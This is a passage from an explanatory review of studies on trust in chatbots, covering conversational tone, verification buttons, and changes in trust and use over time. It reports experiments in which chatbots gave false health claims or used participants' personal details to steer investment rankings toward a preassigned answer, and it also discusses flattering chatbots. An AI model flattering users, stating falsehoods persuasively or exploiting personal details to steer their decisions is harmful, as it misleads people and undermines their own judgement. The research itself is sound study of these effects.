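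The second row of the table is a rare record of whether people actually used a chatbot later. Only about 15 people in one group and six in the other did, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers recognised users by their internet address, so they would have missed someone who took the survey on a laptop at home and later used a phone elsewhere. Even so, only 6.5% of parents who chose the link after seeing reasonable mistakes went on to ask the chatbot a question. This is a good reason not to treat the intentions that Cheng and colleagues recorded as a forecast of use.

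People can also conclude too much from an AI's successes. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether a human or an AI should do a maths problem. After each choice, they learned whether the one they picked had succeeded. The problems came in two labelled sets. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

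At the end, participants chose who should do a final batch from each set. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it both batches and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux think that people who saw the AI beat humans at hard problems assumed it would also beat them at easy ones. A more human presentation seems to encourage that assumption, and some participants still held it after 60 rounds of immediate feedback.

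### A conversational manner

A mistake can reduce trust only if the person notices it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational manner makes false information more believable. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

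People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this is because conversation suppresses the common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't detect emotions or make subjective judgements.

The assistant also came in four versions that differed in how users could check its claims. One had no checking tool, one had a small warning icon, one had a button that users had to press before continuing, and one had a button they could ignore. When checking was optional, nearly half of participants checked. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, so the icon alone didn't reduce it. People who press an optional button may be more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory button is a fairer test of whether checking reduces trust.

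In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. The chatbot was right on three of them, and a browser extension recorded which other pages people visited. Some participants checked regardless of the question and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on differences between participants, such as prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the chatbot's answer. Over repeated consultations, people who trust a chatbot too much are therefore among the least likely to discover that they do.

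Yazan and colleagues also found that people agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. But Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like tone did not affect how much flattery changed people's view of a conflict. Tone may matter more for facts that people can't judge for themselves than for their own quarrels.

### Advice that uses personal details

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can adapt both its tone and its arguments to the user. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested these adaptations separately with 240 US adults who had invested in shares before. Participants ranked three real but anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order. They assigned the chatbot one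 of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the participant's views, and it argued for that ranking throughout.

The chatbot matched its tone to the personality of half the participants. It also tied the same evidence to the lives of an overlapping half, using details such as their age, job, income and values, which made four groups of 60. The table compares the 120 people whose chatbot used personal details with the 120 whose chatbot didn't.

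| | No personal details | Personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking, in places | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt that the chatbot had influenced them (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the chatbot's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its competence (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Would return with similar questions (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |

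The movement figures are totals of how many places each company moved. Participants started about 2.65 places from the chatbot's ranking on average, so those who heard general arguments closed about 37% of the gap and those who heard personal ones closed about 56%. These percentages are similar to a weight of advice. In the UK trial on personal problems, people were also more likely to say they had followed the advice when the chatbot had their personal details.

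Arguments that used personal details changed people's decisions but had no detectable effect on trust, liking or willingness to return, whereas flattery improved people's opinion of a chatbot. A company that tracked only satisfaction and return visits would therefore miss the extra influence. The participants noticed it but evidently still changed their decisions.

Personal arguments may have changed which company people ranked first when the choice was close, without making them much keener to invest in it. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the chatbot's ranking by almost the same amount in both groups (27.6 and 27.4 points on a scale that runs to 200).

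Matching the chatbot's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the tone matched (53.3% compared with 40.8%), but the difference could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. This is consistent with the findings on warm and conversational chatbots, because a tone that suits a reserved person may not be warm or conversational.

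People's stated trust in the chatbot poorly predicted how much it would influence them. Beginner and intermediate investors felt more influenced than advanced investors (5.14 compared with 4.29) and tended to move their rankings further towards the chatbot's, but they rated its honesty and ethics lower (4.75 compared with 5.46). People whose first rankings were furthest from the chatbot's moved the most, partly because they had the most room to move, and they were also the least likely to think its ranking was right.

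### Trust and use over weeks and months

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that people who used chatbots more tended to trust them more, while those who said they understood the technology better tended to trust it less. The 115 participants were mostly young adults studying computer science. Neither correlation shows what caused what, so the survey does not establish that trust and use reinforce each other.

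Luck alone could produce the link between use and trust. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot that gets 90% of their questions right, and each stops for good after one wrong answer. After ten questions, about 35 will still be using it, all of whom will have seen only correct answers. They may think it almost infallible, while the other 65 underestimate it. A survey would find that users trust the chatbot and former users don't, though both groups used the same one. The former users would also get no more answers that could change their minds.

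Real users are often more forgiving than that. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One business owner was relying on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult. An American medical student was not bothered by an invented figure in some investment advice, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

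Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, conclude that people keep using chatbots because they feel more capable with them, even when they doubt the chatbots' accuracy. But the researchers recruited only daily users, so they missed anyone who had given up chatbots after a serious mistake. The interviews do show that people can use a chatbot every day without trusting it, and they may give some of its answers little weight.

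The evidence that experience can correct trust is clearer in programming, because people can usually see when the code they asked for doesn't work. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students rated their trust in a coding assistant after first using it and again after a longer project. Increases were more common after the first use, and decreases became more common after the project. But among students whose trust had risen at first, 49% trusted the assistant still more after the project and 40% trusted it less.

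*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves about using AI to solve problems, found by contrast that participants came to see AI as more reliable overall, although they became more critical of its use in academic theses. The paper interprets this as people calibrating their trust to different contexts. Rising ratings alone can't establish that, because AI also improved over the period, and people are well calibrated only if their trust rose in line with its accuracy.

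Repeated use could also make people more dependent on a chatbot without changing how much they trust it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed their judgements with an AI. Their accuracy was 21% higher with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The size of the decline is uncertain because the study was small. If the same thing happened with financial decisions, people would have good reason to consult a chatbot more often and give its advice more weight, because their own judgement would have become worse.

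On balance, the evidence that trust and use keep increasing each other is weaker than the evidence that a single answer can shift what people say they will do next. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots is the most direct test, and it found an early shift that didn't clearly grow. People also don't automatically correct their trust, because they have to notice mistakes and judge correctly what those mistakes reveal about the chatbot. A student finds out within minutes that a program doesn't run, but the woman who accepts a poor pension valuation may return to the same chatbot for years before she learns it was wrong. If a chatbot assures a man that he owes his brother no apology, he may never find out that the advice was bad.
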